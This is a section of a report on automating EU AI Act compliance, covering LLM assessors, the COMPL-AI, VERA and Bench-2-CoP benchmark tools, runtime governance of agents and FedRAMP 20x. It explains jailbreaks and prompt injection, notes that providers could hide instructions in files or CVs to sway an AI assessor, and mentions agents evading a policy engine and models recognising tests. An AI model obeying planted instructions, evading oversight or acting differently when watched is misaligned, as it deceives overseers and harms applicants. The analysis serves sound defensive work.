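### How closely the models matched the experts

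Ten models received the same excerpts, with the text of the relevant article and almost the same instructions. The main measure of agreement was a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It penalises larger differences more, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one.

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the experts' median | Higher score | Lower score |
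|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
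| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave exactly the median expert score for 60% of the 120 excerpts and came within one point for all but seven, so its kappa of 0.863 should not be read as 86% accuracy. The experts' alpha was only 0.651, but this does not show that the model was more reliable than they were. Alpha measures agreement among individual experts, while the kappa measures the model's agreement with their median, which smooths out their differences.

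A fairer comparison used 60 excerpts to test whether a model could replace one of three experts and agree with the other two at least as well as that expert did. Gemini 2.5 Pro could replace any of the three. GPT-5 and Grok 4 could each replace two, and the other seven models could replace none. On this task, the best model's judgments were about as typical of the group as an expert's.

GPT-4o's kappa fell from 0.775 to 0.654 when it was given only the number of the article and not its text. A model's general ability mattered more than legal training. Two versions of Saul, a language model adapted for legal work, scored 0.183 and 0.596, below all ten general-purpose models.

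All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do. Some of the error patterns may persist, though.

### Lenient models

The weakest model, o3 mini, was also the most lenient, scoring 65 of the 120 excerpts above the experts' median and only two below it. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini scored too high in 42.5% of cases. A 5 instead of a 4 is harmless, because both scores mean that the system probably complies, but a 4 instead of a 2 could be a false pass. Marino and colleagues also treated scores of 4 and 5 as "compliant" and calculated F1, which ranged from 0.736 to 0.913. F1 combines false passes with false alarms, so it does not show how often a model approved a system that the experts would have failed.

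The standard instructions asked for scores that were "rigorous but fair". When Marino and colleagues asked GPT-4o to be harsh instead, its scores went from an average of 0.46 points above the experts' to 0.13 above. Its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722, so the model had become stricter but no better at telling good systems from bad ones.

A second model may not catch the first one's mistakes. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini had a kappa of 0.92 with each other, higher than either had with the experts, which suggests they made many of the same errors. Nothing stops a provider that assesses itself from trying several models and keeping the most favorable verdict. Since o3 was too strict in 41% of cases and o3 mini in under 2%, the choice of model could decide the outcome.

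### Why models did worse at judging research

A model that agrees closely with experts in one field may not do so in another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals to test whether language models prefer the same proposals as experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were close to chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests. Each result could be about ten percentage points too high or too low, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

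One likely reason for the contrast is that a compliance assessor can compare the facts with a legal text, while no text determines which research idea is more promising. If so, models should be most reliable where the Act lists what a provider must do, and least reliable where it requires something "appropriate". The experts in AIReg-Bench disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15, which both contain open-textured terms.

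TASTE also suggests a way to improve compliance benchmarks. Its researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Together with a filter that kept only judgements made with strong confidence, this raised estimated agreement from 53% to 68%. Some of the disagreements had arisen because someone misread a proposal. A similar discussion might have explained the scores of 1, 5 and 5 in AIReg-Bench. The filter is less suitable for compliance, because it would remove the doubtful cases, which are the ones where companies most need advice.

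### From fictional excerpts to real files

AIReg-Bench is much simpler than a real assessment. Each excerpt covers one article and presents a consistent set of facts. A full technical file covers every requirement and may contain contradictions, for example if the data and test sections describe different versions of the ranking model. Each model in the test also had to give a verdict immediately, whereas compliance professionals told Marino and colleagues that assessments often involve long exchanges between lawyers, engineers and regulators.

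The most important difference concerns honesty, because Marino and colleagues told GPT-4.1 mini not to create breaches that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation. The excerpts therefore tend to reveal their own defects, as the one about traffic hazards did. High agreement shows that a model can recognise the significance of a defect the provider has disclosed, but not that it would notice one the provider had left out.

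Roman and colleagues tested their system, CTRAG, on real files in a large professional services firm, using general corporate requirements rather than the AI Act. The test used 45 documents from one organisation and 240 questions, such as whether the organisation's procedures assign staff to respond to security incidents. For each question, the software retrieved a few short passages, and a language model classified them as showing compliance, non-compliance or no evidence either way.

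At first, the models missed most of the failures. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4 identified at most 30% of the non-compliant cases. Adding worked examples raised this to 55%. Roman and colleagues then counted missing evidence as a failure, reasoning that a company that meets a requirement can usually document it. In the final version, GPT-4 caught 85% of the failures, and 72% of the failures it reported were real.

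The published percentages imply the following counts, which add up to 183 questions, not 240:

| | Software passed it | Software failed it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement met | 83 | 25 |
| Requirement not met | 11 | 64 |

About one pass in eight was therefore wrong. Even so, the firm reported that its reviewers needed about 60% less effort than before.

These results may not carry over to the AI Act. The example question about security staff has a much clearer answer than the question of whether a ranking model is accurate enough. Roman and colleagues also did not measure how often the firm's analysts agreed with each other. The worked examples taught the models the firm's conventions, such as accepting that a supplier complied if its cloud provider did. This makes a model's answers agree more with those of the people who check its work, but their conventions may be wrong under a different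 law.

### Can fluent documentation earn a pass?

Suppose the ranking company states in its file that specialists reviewed the training data thoroughly and found them representative. A competitor reports in its file that only 6% of the applicants in its data were over 50, and explains what it did about this. The competitor has provided more evidence, but its file also contains more that a model could mark down. If models give higher scores to files that admit fewer problems, companies will learn to disclose less.

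Marino and colleagues acknowledge that providers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable verdict, but AIReg-Bench does not measure how well this would work. In a simple experiment to measure it, researchers could describe the same system twice, once plainly and once in polished prose that omits the main defect, and compare the scores.

Providers can easily exploit any such weakness by using a language model to rewrite a file until another model approves it. Tao and colleagues warn that outside auditors may find inaccuracies harder to detect as polished compliance documents become easier to produce. A provider could also hide instructions to the model in its file, as job applicants can in their CVs.

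The best defence is to give no credit for a claim without evidence. A statement that specialists reviewed the data would earn no credit until the company linked it to a record of the review, preferably one with the kind of attestation described earlier. Roman and colleagues apply the same principle when they treat missing evidence as a failure. This rule will cause more false alarms, but a company can usually resolve them by supplying the missing record.

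People also need to check some of the passes. In the CTRAG results, checking 20 of the 94 passes at random would give a 94% chance of finding at least one of the 11 false ones.

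## Testing the AI model itself

A test of the model may reveal a defect that the provider left out of its documentation. Most automated tests are benchmarks, which give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score its answers. A score has no legal meaning until someone connects it to a requirement. *COMPL-AI Framework* (Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues, 2024) was the first detailed attempt to do this for language models under the EU AI Act. COMPL-AI is open-source software from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, and is one of the 12 public tools that Tao and colleagues examined.

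A European Commission spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI at its launch, according to Tech Monitor. But Guldimann and colleagues warn that it is not official auditing software and that nobody should treat its results as legally binding.

### How resistance to cyberattack becomes a score

COMPL-AI gets from the law to a number in four steps. A fifth step, setting a pass mark, is missing.

| Step | Resistance to cyberattack in COMPL-AI |
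|---|---|
| Principle | Technical robustness and safety |
| Technical requirement | The model should resist jailbreaks and prompt injection |
| Benchmark | TensorTrust and LLM RuLES |
| Result | The average of the two scores, from 0 to 1 |
| Threshold | None |

The principle comes from Recital 27 of the Act, which is not binding, while the requirement comes mainly from Article 15, under which high-risk systems must resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. Guldimann and colleagues took this to cover two kinds of attack on a language model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Prompt injection adds new instructions to the model's input to override the original ones.

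TensorTrust comes from an online game in which a model guards a password. The attacker wins if the model reveals the password or grants access without it. Players produced 126,000 attacks, and a model's score is the share of tested attacks that fail. LLM RuLES has 14 scenarios with fixed rules, such as keeping a secret or refereeing rock-paper-scissors. Its score is the share of test cases in which the model breaks no rule.

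| Model | TensorTrust | LLM RuLES | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Claude 3 Opus comes first only because both benchmarks count equally. If LLM RuLES counted for three-quarters, GPT-4 Turbo would lead 0.82 to 0.78. Guldimann and colleagues chose equal weights because the Act does not rank its requirements, but the Act does not make them equal either.

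The score also covers only part of Article 15, which requires protection against tampering with training data and measures to detect and respond to attacks. An obvious threat to the applicant-ranking software is an applicant who hides instructions in a CV. A password game is only a rough guide to how well the software would resist that.

### The 18 requirements

Guldimann and colleagues combined the Act's rules for high-risk systems with those for general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT. They organized these rules into 18 technical requirements in six groups, and found benchmarks for 12 of the requirements.

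| Principle group | Requirements with benchmarks | Requirements without benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | None | None |
| Technical robustness and safety | Robustness, resistance to cyberattack | Corrigibility |
| Privacy and data governance | Suitable training data, copyright, user privacy | None |
| Transparency | Capabilities and limitations, interpretability, disclosure that the user is dealing with an AI, traceability of generated text | Explainability, summary of risks, summary of evaluations, general description |
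| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Absence of bias, absence of discrimination | None |
| Social and environmental well-being | Harmful content | Environmental impact |

The first group is empty because human oversight depends on the whole product and the people who use it. For example, no benchmark of a model could measure whether recruiters have time to question its rankings.

Some of the translations are debatable. Guldimann and colleagues derive corrigibility from Article 7, which refers to how easily an AI system's outcomes can be corrected or reversed. But that article sets out how the Commission decides which uses belong on the high-risk list, and does not require providers to make outcomes correctable. For interpretability, COMPL-AI measures whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. This is useful, but it would not help a recruiter understand why a model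 ranked an applicant third.

### What the 2024 tests found

Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models, all of which newer models have since surpassed. The smaller models were much less robust than the larger ones. Strong general ability did not guarantee good results on other measures. Qwen1.5-72B, for example, scored 0.71 for capabilities but had the lowest score for interpretability. All the models scored poorly on discrimination, between 0.37 and 0.63.

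Only nine of the 12 benchmarked requirements produced scores that differed between models. The requirement on training data had no scores because nobody outside the developers could inspect that data. Every model scored 0 for traceability because none came with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies generated text. Every model scored 1 for privacy, but the test consisted only of requests for the email addresses of people in one public dataset. Guldimann and colleagues consider this privacy test largely ineffective without access to the real training data.

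A benchmark can distinguish between models and still reward the wrong behaviour. One of the two discrimination tests has a model predict whether people have a high income, then compares its predictions for men and women. Two of the models got a perfect score of 1.00, but the test ignores accuracy, so a model that gave everyone the same answer would also score 1.00.

Guldimann and colleagues concluded, without needing a benchmark, that none of the 12 models fully complied with the Act, mainly because their developers had disclosed too little about training.

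ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are now rebuilding the tool. Their *COMPL-AI* page describes a second version that runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing framework. The new version replaces some benchmarks with harder ones and often requires written answers where the first version compared the probabilities of multiple-choice options, so scores from the two versions are not comparable, even on the same benchmark. The current list still has two tests for cyberattack, but none for copyright, user privacy, training data or watermarks.

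### VERA: opening up the score

A score is of limited use to a manager who cannot see what produced it. At the French bank BNP Paribas, engineers ran the benchmarks and brought a summary slide to the model approval meeting. When a reviewer asked why one model had scored 0.50 for disclosing that it was an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten answers used to calculate the score. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source dashboard that the bank now uses to make such checks easier.

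VERA lets a reviewer select a model in a web browser, run public benchmarks and see scores for the 12 requirements that COMPL-AI can measure. Clicking on a score shows the benchmarks behind it, their results and one of the model's answers. The exported report identifies the test run it came from. VERA also records the electricity each run uses, although for general-purpose models the Act requires documentation of the energy consumption of the model itself.

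VERA combines four of the scores into a "Trust Factor" out of 100. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the calculation is:

| Requirement | Weight | Score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to cyberattack | 35% | 0.375 | 13.13 |
| Harmful content | 25% | 0.750 | 18.75 |
| Privacy | 20% | 0.728 | 14.56 |
| Robustness | 20% | 1.000 | 20.00 |
| Trust Factor | | | 66.4 |

More than half of these points measure almost nothing about the model. The privacy test scanned 230 invented bank documents and never used the model. The robustness score came from a simpler substitute test, because the software running the model did not provide the probabilities that the proper test requires. All four models that Quériaux and colleagues tested got the same scores on both tests.

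VERA marks a substitute score in its detailed results but not on the main gauge. Quériaux and colleagues added the mark after a reviewer mistook a substitute score for a real one. A reader can find these weaknesses because VERA shows the parts of the score, but a manager who looks only at the gauge will miss them.

The pass mark is also the bank's own choice. A model needs 70 points for a green rating, and the four models scored between 58.9 and 67.0. With a pass mark of 65, three would have been rated green. Quériaux and colleagues call these limits policy choices and do not present them as legal conclusions.

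Ten people also answered factual questions about a completed test, first using the raw files and then using VERA. Correct answers rose from 27 out of 60 to 42. Some of that gain may come from practice, since everyone used VERA second. Participants got worse at one task, counting the benchmarks behind a result. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, so the study does not show whether VERA helps the compliance staff it was designed for. None of the four model tests contributed to a decision to release a model.

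### Bench-2-CoP: which risks do benchmarks cover?

General-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and the EU's code of practice sets out how providers can meet them. For the most capable models, it covers four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control over AI. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how well popular benchmarks cover these risks:

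1. They reviewed which benchmarks five leading developers reported, and chose five of them. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of difficult expert questions, for a total of 194,955 questions.
2. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions, using the code's list of 13 capabilities and nine propensities. A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do.
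3. Three language models labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.
4. Gemini labelled all the questions.
5. The researchers decided which labels were relevant to each systemic risk and added up the questions.

The last column of the table picks out the capabilities most directly connected to each risk.

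| Risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most relevant capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulation, persuasion or deception |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading human oversight, self-replication or automated AI research |

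Only 0.3% of the questions test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive. Harmful manipulation looks well covered only because Prandi and colleagues include hallucination and bias in it. They count an ordinary exam question as a test of hallucination, since a model that does not know the answer may invent one. They also count a question more than once in the total if it has several relevant labels.

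The CBRN figure is inflated too. More than half of the questions it counts are labelled as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and almost all of those come from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini gave that label to about three-quarters of the exam's questions, which is implausible for an academic test. Most of the 844 questions on loss of control test knowledge of ethical theories, and a model could answer these perfectly and still resist being shut down.

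The selection of benchmarks makes testing in general look worse than it was. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, as well as biosecurity tests from SecureBio that OpenAI and Anthropic had used. They also acknowledge that developers commission specialised tests from outside organisations and often keep the results confidential. Their study shows that the most popular public benchmarks cannot support a full risk assessment, but it does not show that nobody tests for these risks.

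### Have newer tests filled the gaps?

Public tests now cover some of the neglected risks. The UK AI Security Institute's collection, *Inspect Evals*, includes a test in which a "con-artist" model tries to persuade another model to donate money. Another test uses 500 expert-written prompts on national security and public safety. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

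The compliance tools are less advanced in covering loss of control. COMPL-AI's developers plan to add the code's safety and security chapter, but their current list has no test for self-replication or evading human oversight.

Better public benchmarks would still not satisfy the code, because putting a fixed list of questions to the public version of a model meets neither of two requirements for providers that sign it. First, they must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's full abilities, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These methods may include extra computing time, tools or further training, and must reflect what likely misusers could do. Second, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), they must bring in independent evaluators, unless the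 model is demonstrably as safe as an earlier one or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

### Singapore's test software

Singapore's government supports free test software through the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation's AI Verify is a testing framework and software toolkit that helps companies be more open about how their AI systems work. Its other main tool, Project Moonshot, tests language models and the applications that use them. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024) reports that Moonshot was released in open beta on 31 May 2024.

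Moonshot runs benchmarks and helps with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to AI Verify Foundation's *moonshot cicd* page, it can also run tests automatically whenever a company deploys a new model or update. Moonshot now includes step-by-step support for IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines that reached version 1.0 in January. IMDA drew on a pilot of real-world tests involving more than 30 companies. FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications* lists the kit's original four risks as hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts.

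Unlike COMPL-AI, the kit focuses on the finished application. In July 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA opened a testing programme that pairs companies with specialist testers. The testers must be able to distinguish a test of the application from a test of the underlying model (AI Verify Foundation, 2025).

Singapore is also trying to make testers more reliable and their results easier to compare. In May, EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) described an accreditation programme for testing companies, due to start by the third quarter. Singapore has also proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*. The guidelines are still voluntary, and a good result in Moonshot does not give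 a product a presumption of conformity in the EU.

### What a score can establish

A benchmark score shows how one version of a model performed on certain questions with certain settings. Even if attestation proves that the test took place, the result may differ under other conditions.

Small differences in method can change a score. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that published scores on BLEU, a common measure of text similarity, are not comparable because programs process the text differently. If a language model judges the answers, it may favour longer answers or those from related models. The order of two answers can shift its verdicts by 5 to 15 percentage points. An auditor therefore needs the test code, the settings and the identity of any AI judge as well as the score.

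**Contamination and saturation.** A benchmark is contaminated if its questions were in a model's training data. A high score may then reflect memory. Prandi and colleagues point out that OpenAI used data from two mathematics benchmarks to train GPT-4. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model scores so high that the results no longer distinguish them. In the 2024 COMPL-AI tests, all 12 models scored between 0.96 and 0.99 for avoiding harmful content.

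COMPL-AI's developers are replacing benchmarks for both reasons, but replacements also become less useful over time. Their new list includes SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. Keeping questions secret or changing them frequently would help, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check whether the questions were fair.

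Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports increased signs of such recognition.

**Model and product.** Article 15 applies to the high-risk system, while COMPL-AI tests only the model. The rest of the product can make it safer or more dangerous. Suppose the ranking company uses a model that resists 84% of attacks, as Claude 3 Opus did in TensorTrust. Without a filter, an attacker who tries five different attacks has about a 58% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent. If the company adds a filter that catches 90% of the attacks the model doesn't resist, fewer than 2% of all attacks will succeed, but the model's score will stay the same.

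The company would get better evidence by hiding instructions in test CVs, running the CVs through the complete product, and counting how many applicants gained a higher rank. That test would also cover the program that extracts text from each CV and any filter before or after the model. The company could still use public benchmarks to choose between models before building the product.

**Legal thresholds.** Even a perfect test of the finished product would not determine how much resistance is "appropriate". Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot turn their scores into findings of compliance until there are concrete standards. A company can set its own pass mark, as BNP Paribas did and Governance-as-Code proposes, but a court or authority does not have to accept it.

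A bad score can be more useful as legal evidence than a good one. Of the attacks in one public collection, 69% succeeded against Mistral-7B. A provider that relies on that model alone would struggle to argue that its security was appropriate under any reasonable threshold. A score of 0.95 would show only that most of the attacks in the collection had failed, and a determined attacker could try others.

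## Monitoring a changing system and repairing it automatically

A test result describes one version of a system at one time. The applicant-ranking software will keep changing after its release, and so will the people who apply through it and the rules it must meet. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the EU AI Act tacitly assumes that a system has clear limits when a company deploys it and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but somebody must first notice the change.

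### What can change, and when to check again

| Change | Example | How the company would notice | What to check again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Many more people over 50 start to apply | Comparison of new applications with the training data | Accuracy and bias by age |
| Model version | A supplier updates the model that reads CVs | A new hash or, for a model used over the internet, different answers to fixed test questions | Every test that used the old version |
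| Tools | An engineer connects the software to email | The release record | Cybersecurity, logging and human oversight |
| Use | A hospital hires nurses with software built for warehouse jobs | Job titles in the logs | Intended purpose first, then data and accuracy |
| Law | A new harmonised standard sets a pass mark | A person or service that follows legal changes | Stored results against the new pass mark |

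When only the law changes, a company that kept its measurements as well as its pass-or-fail verdicts can compare a stored result of 95.5% with the new pass mark without repeating the test.

New users can also change how a system behaves. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran an office vending machine. An improved version did much better than the first in Anthropic's offices, but the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console at the *Wall Street Journal*.

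A workable rule is to record what each check depends on and repeat the check when any of those things changes. Correcting a typo in the manual would then trigger a check of the manual but no bias test. Repeating every check after every change would be wasteful, but the company can't wait until someone declares a substantial modification, because it needs the checks to make that decision. Some checks should also run on fixed dates, because the mix of applicants can change without a release.

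The company should compare each new version with the one it originally assessed. Suppose every monthly update lowers the software's accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, and the company tolerates a drop of two points. The sixth update would fail, because accuracy would then be 2.4 points below the original. If the company compared each version only with the previous month's, every update would pass, even though the software would lose 4.8 points in a year.

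### Checks that block a release

A release gate is a set of checks that a new version must pass before it reaches customers. In one design that Nirujan and colleagues review, the gate is "fail-closed", meaning it blocks a version if a result is bad or if evidence is missing or unverifiable. Another design requires fairness tests, explanations and human approval for high-risk models and has lighter requirements for others.

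For the ranking software, a gate could repeat the CV-layout test, confirm that the hashes match and check that the technical documentation describes this version. If the gate is strict, a missing document could hold up an urgent security fix. The company therefore needs an emergency route, with a named person who approves each use and a deadline for completing the checks afterwards.

### Checks during operation

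A gate can test a version only on data the company already has. Once the software is in use, monitors can examine real applications. They usually run in a separate program, on copies of the applications, so that users don't have to wait. Nirujan and colleagues describe a cybersecurity system that detected a shift in its data within 18 seconds while handling 2,300 requests a second and answering each in about 50 milliseconds.

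One common measure of such a shift is the population stability index, which compares each group's share of the old and new data:

PSI = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose 50% of the people in the training data were under 30, 40% were aged 30 to 50 and 10% were over 50, but those groups now make up 35%, 40% and 25% of applicants. The population stability index is 0.19. A common rule of thumb treats a value between 0.1 and 0.25 as a moderate shift, even though the share of applicants over 50 has more than doubled. A company that responds only when the index reaches 0.25 could miss a change that matters a great deal under discrimination law.

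The index also doesn't show whether the rankings have become less accurate. The company can't fully check this because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job. Medicine has a similar problem when a warning leads doctors to treat a patient, because the treatment may prevent the predicted event and leave it unclear whether the warning was right. Nirujan and colleagues describe a partial solution from radiology. A language model extracts a diagnosis from each radiologist's report, software compares it with the imaging AI's finding, and staff review the disagreements. The ranking company could similarly compare its rankings with recruiters' independent judgements, although recruiters make mistakes too.

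Too many alarms can make monitoring useless. If 40 systems each run 50 checks a day and 1% of the checks raise a false alarm, staff will receive 20 false alarms a day. Nirujan and colleagues report that people who get repeated alarms they can't act on may ignore the monitors or switch them off. An alarm is more useful if it identifies a likely cause, such as a fault in the program that extracts text from CVs rather than a real change in the applicants. After a serious failure, the software could send applications to recruiters unranked.

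Few developers keep the records that this kind of monitoring needs. One study in the same review examined 85 open-source projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation. Their developers routinely logged technical performance but rarely logged fairness results or privacy settings.

### Why an AI agent's whole path matters

An AI agent decides its own steps while it works, so it can break a rule through a series of actions that are each permitted. For example, a recruitment agent might read an applicant's request for a medical adjustment and later email an outside interviewer. Each action is permitted, but together they could disclose health data. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that software must therefore evaluate each proposed step together with the steps already taken. Ordinary access permissions can't do this, because they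 depend only on who is acting and what kind of action it is. An instruction in the agent's prompt makes a leak less likely but cannot prevent it.

In their design, a program called a policy engine intercepts each step before it happens. Every rule takes up to four inputs:

- the agent's registered details, such as its purpose, owner and risk class
- the steps it has taken so far
- the step it proposes to take
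- a shared record of relevant actions by the organisation's other agents

Each rule returns the probability, from 0 to 1, that the step would break it. The same inputs must always give the same number so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. To save time, the engine keeps a short summary of the path (for example, whether a person has given approval) instead of rereading every step.

Kaptein and colleagues give eight example rules. Three need only the agent's details and can run before a task starts. They check that nobody has altered the agent since registration, that its documentation is complete and that it is working within permitted hours. The other five depend on the path:

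- The agent must run a personal-data check before it uses personal data.
- A high-risk agent needs human approval before any external action.
- Sending data outside becomes riskier the more sensitive the data that the agent has read.
- An agent that has seen data on one side of an information barrier may not act on the other side.
- The risk score rises with the number of steps, up to a maximum.

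The third rule divides the highest sensitivity rating the agent has encountered by the highest possible rating. If the recruitment agent has read health data rated 4 out of 5, an external email scores 0.8. If it has read only a job advert rated 1, the same email scores 0.2.

The engine then combines the scores of all the rules:

combined score = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

If the score is low, the step goes ahead. A higher score pauses the agent so that the engine can add guidance or ask a person for approval, and scores in the highest range end the task. The organisation sets the score thresholds.

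The formula gives the true probability of a violation only if the rules' risks are independent. If two rules react to the same email for the same reason, the engine counts one risk twice. Small scores also accumulate, so ten rules that each return 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the engine could block a step that no single rule would block. They recommend that organisations first run new rules without enforcing them.

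The proposal leaves larger problems unsolved, and Kaptein and colleagues ran no experiments. Their example implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company where two of them work. The implementation's scores indicate only how serious a concern is, because nobody has yet compared them with actual violation rates. An agent that can write and run code might bypass the engine, or hide a forbidden action inside a script that the engine treats as one step. If an agent delegates work, it's unclear how much of the second agent's history should count against the first. Human approval doesn't solve these problems either, because a reviewer who gets too many requests may approve them all.

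The design also assumes that agents do not plan around the rules. Kaptein and colleagues considered this assumption reasonable for the agents of early 2026, but fragile. It is harder to rely on now that OpenAI has reported more signs that a recent model recognises when someone is testing it.

### FedRAMP 20x as a precedent

Cloud security offers a working example of continuous, machine-readable evidence. The US programme FedRAMP long relied on written descriptions and yearly assessments. Under its newer route, 20x, providers use automated checks to show that their security works. The checks cover Key Security Indicators, which describe outcomes, such as the provider managing its machines' settings automatically and continually reviewing them for drift.

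FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers in the second pilot to repeat automated checks at least every seven days, or every three days under a stricter requirement. Providers had to repeat checks of things other than machines, such as staff procedures, every three months. They had to treat a failed check, or a breakdown in the checking process itself, as a security weakness. Outside assessors examined whether the checks were effective and covered the whole service, and could not rely on screenshots as evidence of security.

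The permanent rules still require a yearly independent assessment for all but the entry-level class. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) also separates evidence that a measure exists from evidence that it works. A provider must show that its firewall rules are in place, and then that the firewall is blocking traffic. The ranking company could do the same for human oversight by showing first that recruiters have a button to reverse a ranking, and then, in a trial, that they notice and reverse bad rankings.

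The programme is growing, but it is still young:

- **First pilot, April to September 2025.** FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports 26 complete submissions. Reviewers finished only 13 during the pilot because of unexpected demand.
- **Second pilot, November 2025 to March 2026.** FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions. It approved the first group on 6 March and six more providers by 27 April.
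- **Regular programme, since June 2026.** By 3 November there were seven full certifications at the entry level, Class A, according to Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. The AI company Perplexity had just received the first at Class C, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level. Nearly 100 more products had started the process.

About 26 other products, including ChatGPT, held certifications from the pilots. No product yet held a full certification at Class B or at Class D, the highest level.

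These results show that companies can supply such evidence and that a government will accept it. FedRAMP's reviews of the pilots cover participation and lessons but not security outcomes, so they don't establish whether 20x services suffer fewer breaches. The automated process also still needed human judgement. Human review became the bottleneck in the first pilot, and assessors in the second were unsure how deeply to test.

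Cloud security is also easier to automate than most of the AI Act. One of the indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), optional for some providers, calls for software that automatically restores machines to their intended state. Such software works because the provider has recorded what that state is. When a ranking model treats older applicants unfairly, there may be no correct version to restore.

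### Repairs and their side effects

If a recent update caused the fault, the simplest repair is to go back to the last version that passed. This won't help if the applicants or the law have changed, or if the fault was there from the start. In those cases, the company has to choose among other repairs, which address different defects and carry different risks.

| Repair | Defect it addresses | Evidence that it worked | What it can damage |
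|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting data | Errors, duplicates or missing groups in the training data | A new sample matches the original records | Unusual but genuine records, which software may delete as errors |
| Retraining on more or better data | Inaccurate rankings | Better results for every group on applications the model has never seen | Things the old model did well |
| Fine-tuning | A particular behaviour, such as marking down career breaks | The behaviour is rarer in new and differently worded CVs | Other abilities, and safeguards against misuse |
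| Removing learned information | The influence of data the company should not have used | The model behaves like one trained without the data | Accuracy, especially in similar cases |
| Privacy-preserving training | Personal data that outsiders can extract from the model | A mathematical guarantee, and failed attempts at extraction | Accuracy, often most for small groups |
| Rewriting documents | An incomplete or outdated description | The file matches the system in use | The honesty of the file, if the real fault remains |

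Marino and Lane suggest similar pairings but have not tested them in a compliance system. They expect some of the necessary tools do not exist yet, because parts of the law depend on unsolved problems in areas such as transparency and human oversight.

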